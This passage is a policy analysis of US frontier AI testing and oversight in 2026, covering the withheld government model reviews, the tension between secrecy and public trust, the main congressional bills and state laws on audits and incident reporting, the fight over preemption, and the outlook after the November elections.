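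Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions, according to ABC News, but said in a general statement that Trump had set up the Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks. Officials have not publicly given any reasons for withholding reports on particular models, though they could have good ones.

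### What secret testing can do for trust

Secrecy is clearly justified for test questions, unpatched flaws and some other information. A detailed report on what an unreleased model can do would show foreign spies which model to steal. If developers knew the exact threshold for a covered model, those that wanted to avoid review could aim just below it. Companies would probably also share less with the government if they expected the information to become public.

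Secret tests can make AI safer too. Suppose 10 out of every 100 new models have a serious flaw. If reviewers find eight of the flaws and companies fix six of those, four flawed models reach the public. If much worse reviewers find just one flaw and the company fixes it, nine flawed models reach the public. In both cases, people outside the process see 100 new models and an assurance that the government looked at them. They therefore have no more reason to trust the models after the better review, even though those models are more trustworthy.

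People then have to rely on their opinion of the government, and most Americans in the Pew survey had little confidence in it to regulate AI. An official assurance may therefore do little to build trust, since the seals that Wischnewski and colleagues tested raised trust only among people who already trusted the institution behind them. AI companies can't easily reassure the public either. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

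At the December 3 meeting, the task force and the companies repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That view may well be right, but most people can't judge the mathematics. They could take some comfort if independent cryptographers had seen the evidence and agreed.

Government researchers crash-test cars and publish the results, as ABC News pointed out, so buyers can compare cars. AI testing can't be as open, because some results could help someone attack a target such as a hospital, which isn't a risk with crash-test results. Still, much of what the White House is withholding has little to do with attacks. It could publish which companies take part, how long reviewers get, whether they test with safeguards off, and who can see the results. It could also publish how many models it reviewed and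 how many needed fixes, perhaps after a year's delay, since only a few companies make frontier models and readers might otherwise guess which one had the problem.

People with security clearances could check the secret part on the public's behalf. The intelligence committees in Congress or an inspector general could read a sample of reviews and say publicly whether the conclusions matched the evidence. That would reassure fewer people than open results, but the public would not have to rely only on the word of the White House and the companies.

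The government already has public rules for handling software flaws that its own agencies discover. In 2017 the White House published the charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The charter names the agencies involved and lists what they must consider, while most individual decisions stay secret. The White House could publish the rules for reviewing frontier models in the same way, without revealing the test questions or the score that makes a model "covered".

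## Writing testing into law

The White House can suspend a testing program it has set up, change the program's rules or keep those rules secret. An act of Congress would be harder to undo and could cover companies that never volunteered. As of August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected bills, included only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns sexual images published without consent. Congress does not seem to have passed a general law on AI testing since then.

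### The choices a legislator faces

The most basic choice is whether to require testing or leave it voluntary. Voluntary testing gives methods time to improve before a law makes them hard to change, but the companies with the most to hide can decline.

A federal center or a government-licensed private firm could do the required testing, but either might feel pressure to report favorable results. The center answers to a president who may want good news, and the firm wants to keep its customers.

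The law also needs to define which AI systems it covers. If it covered only frontier models, it would bind a handful of companies and aim to prevent rare disasters. Extending it to every high-risk use would bring in thousands of hospitals, lenders and employers, and the aim would be to prevent everyday harms such as bad advice about benefits. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which Steptoe lists as introduced, is closer to this broader approach. It would protect people from biased algorithms and let them sue.

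Publishing test results helps buyers, but keeping them confidential makes companies more willing to share them. A law could make each model's overall result public and give the details only to the government.

The hardest choice may be what the law should do when a model fails a test. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also fails 10% of the safe ones. Eight dangerous models and nine safe ones would fail. If the law blocked every model that failed, more than half of the blocked models would be safe, and two dangerous ones would still pass. With a test this imprecise, a failure should probably lead to a deeper examination before any ban. But if a failure had no consequences, a company could release the eight dangerous models anyway.

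### What the main bills would do

| Proposal | Must companies take part? | Who tests or checks | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST AI Act (S. 1633) | No | NIST and the Department of Energy, in pilot testbeds | AI systems, especially those that federal agencies use | In a Senate committee since May 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | No | CAISI, with a consortium and testbeds | AI in general | Introduced February 26, 2026 |
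| Great American AI Act | Yes | Licensed private bodies | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Yes, with duties that vary by company size | Licensed private bodies | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | In House committees since July 23, 2026 |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Yes | A new board in the Department of Commerce | Frontier models | Blocked in the Senate on September 29, 2026 |
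| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes | Department of Energy | Models above a computing threshold | Introduced in 2025 |

The TEST AI Act would help the benefits agency most. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial site that summarizes bills, NIST and the Department of Energy would build testbeds within two years to measure reliability, privacy, security and bias, and would publish their strategy. The agency could use their methods to check its chatbot's 2% claim. But the bill would not require the agency to fix or withdraw a chatbot that failed.

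The Future of AI Innovation Act would write CAISI into law. According to congress.wiki, it would also create testbeds that expire after seven years, protect some of the confidential data that companies provide, and extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts through 2035. The hiring authority could ease CAISI's staffing problem. The bill is roughly what the trade associations have asked for, since it would make the center more secure without requiring anything of their members.

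In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, which includes much of that bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would make some of the AI Action Plan's requests legal duties. CAISI would have to meet with agencies and companies twice a year and produce resources that help agencies run evaluations. It would also resume work on authenticating AI-generated content, which was dropped from its mission in 2025. The commerce secretary would still appoint the director, so writing the center into law would not by itself protect it from political pressure.

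The draft's main requirements apply to frontier developers. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a company that develops one counts as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Independent verification organizations, the federally licensed private bodies that Fathom promotes, would audit these companies.

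A computing threshold is easy to check but can go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for the same ability, a model that takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.8 × 10²⁶ and fall outside the law. The revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a well-funded startup could train a dangerous model before it sold anything.

The auditors would find it very difficult to decide whether a company's safeguards are acceptable. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, through weapons, cyberattacks, certain other crimes or loss of control. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose a model would bring $10 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model passes if the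 chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, an expected loss of $1 billion, and fails if it is 1 in 50, an expected loss of $20 billion. No current test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so auditors would probably end up judging whether a company's procedures looked sensible.

In July the sponsors introduced the frontier part separately as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors. The bill keeps the computing threshold but defines a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or started to (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This closes the startup gap in the definition, although a small developer's duties may be light. Duties would depend on the company's size and include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and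 incident reports (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King supports this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the law. The verifiers would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate if followed properly, so they would also need to check that the developer follows it.

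### Bills that would require government testing

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass the bill that failed on September 29, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). It would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce with the power to set enforceable standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, whereas Executive Order 14409 allows a voluntary review of at most 30 days. Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

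Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, so the result doesn't show how a majority would have voted. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws. Earlier that month, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had also failed to get unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

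Warner had proposed a different tester in July. His Secure A.I. Development Act would require companies to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release, and would fine those that didn't at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). If a model earned $20 million a day, the minimum fine would be only 0.5% of that. The fine is for failing to hand over the weights, not for releasing a model that did badly in the NSA's tests.

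The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is stricter because it would bar companies from releasing covered models without complying. The Department of Energy would run the tests and draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Hawley called for mandatory testing again on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, so the idea has at least some Republican support.

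### The White House's objection to a new regulator

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that recommended against creating any new federal body to write rules for AI. Under the framework, existing regulators would handle AI in their own fields, supported by industry-led standards.

Leaving oversight to existing regulators makes sense for many uses of AI. The Food and Drug Administration already knows how to judge a medical device, and bank regulators know what a fair loan decision looks like. A new AI agency would have to learn both jobs, and companies might get conflicting orders from two regulators.

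The argument is weaker for frontier models. A general-purpose model that could help someone build a weapon doesn't belong to any one sector, and no regulator has the job of deciding whether a company may release it. CAISI has some of the expertise but no power to make rules.

Warner's board clearly conflicts with the White House position. The TEST AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act don't, because they rely on voluntary standards. The FRONTIER Act falls in between, because private verifiers would do most of the judging, but whoever licensed them would have some of a regulator's power.

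### State laws that press on Congress

States have moved faster than the federal government. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report before they release or modify a model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

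Both laws mostly leave testing to the companies. Illinois legislators went further in spring 2026, passing a frontier bill that requires annual outside audits. The Great American AI Act appeared soon afterward (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). In September, California enacted one law that sets up certification for independent AI evaluators and another that sets up registration for AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). California could therefore approve evaluators before the federal government licenses any.

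These laws give a more concrete picture of a patchwork than a count of 700 bills does, and they make it look more manageable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. A large AI company can probably comply with several such laws by preparing one set of documents and meeting the shortest reporting deadline. Separate annual audits in several states would cost more, especially if each state required its own auditor.

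A single federal rule could also be weaker than what it replaced. If Congress adopted the deadlines in Warner's blocked bill and overrode California's, companies would have twice as long to report an ordinary incident and three times as long to report an urgent one.

### Testing in exchange for preemption

Industry groups first sought preemption of state AI laws while offering little in return. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. The vote suggested that Congress would not override state laws without replacing them with federal protections. Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but an executive order can't repeal them on its own. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and several colleagues have introduced a bill to undo the order, and his office noted that the administration had since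 renewed its call for preemption (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium*).

The Great American AI Act would have required frontier developers to accept outside audits and, in exchange, barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The ban would have overridden a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, although that law has little to do with catastrophes. A state rule requiring pharmacies to test their AI assistants on children's doses would have been more likely to survive, because it concerns how a business uses a model.

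Senate negotiators have discussed a similar exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was still working with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risks.

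Whether the trade is fair could depend on timing. Suppose a law stopped states from regulating as soon as the president signed it, but the government needed 18 months to license verifiers and complete the first audits. Half of the three years of preemption would pass without the audits meant to justify it. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the audits began.

#### How each side sees it

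Many companies want the trade, but with lighter requirements. OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate talks, according to Gold and Wu's *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026). A story carried by ArcaMax reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, backed the House effort in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing rules that it feared could expose trade secrets.

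State officials have more to lose from giving up state power over AI, and officials in both parties have resisted doing so. Forty attorneys general from both parties opposed the 2025 moratorium. When Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed the evaluator and auditor laws, he called on the federal government to do its part. Republican-run Florida is trying to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, as Lau and colleagues reported.

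Civil society groups disagree about how much preemption to accept in exchange for good federal testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation would accept some, but only over the functions that a strong federal system takes on, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. It also says that passing a federal test should not protect a company from lawsuits. If a model passed an audit for weapons risks and then told parents the wrong dose of medicine for their child, the parents could still sue. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group argues that the government should do the checking at first, because a private market for independent assurance doesn't yet exist.

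The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, called the Great American AI Act "the best attempt" so far at a federal framework for frontier models. But it opposed passing the draft as written because it wanted narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. A safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and the Washington Examiner reported that labor groups also opposed it.

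The FRONTIER Act won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside auditing of AI, praised the act's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions, according to Capitol Releases. AVERI would naturally welcome a law that requires audits, but the praise suggests a deal is possible.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Schatz had suggested working on AI in the session after the election, but that leaves very little time.

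The change matters because the majority decides which bills get hearings and votes. In September the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, was telling AI companies to regulate themselves, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted "decisive congressional action immediately", according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, but he, like any senator, can still block a request for unanimous consent. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, so Democrats will also need Republican votes.

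The election also strengthened the states' bargaining position. If Congress passes nothing, state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down, so companies that want preemption now have to offer Democrats something for it. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were already preparing in early October for a Democratic Congress.

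Trump can still veto any bill Congress passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Congress toward light regulation that addresses the main concerns. Cato favors this outcome, but the president's views do make it more likely than a strict licensing law.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, or a new version of it, has the best chance of becoming law. It has industry support, its main ideas already appear in a bipartisan House draft, and it creates no new rulemaking body. Congress could easily add the TEST AI Act's testbeds to the same package. Such a law would make more tests available but wouldn't require companies to use them.

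A revised FRONTIER Act is less likely but possible. Trump would get at least some preemption, and Democrats would get compulsory audits. The Accord makes such a deal somewhat easier for him to defend, because it already commits six companies to outside auditors and says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The two sides could still fail to agree on which state laws to override or who licenses the auditors.

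Warner's board and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill are the least likely to be enacted. A serious AI accident could change Trump's mind about them. Otherwise, supporters would have to override a veto, which takes two thirds of the votes in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.
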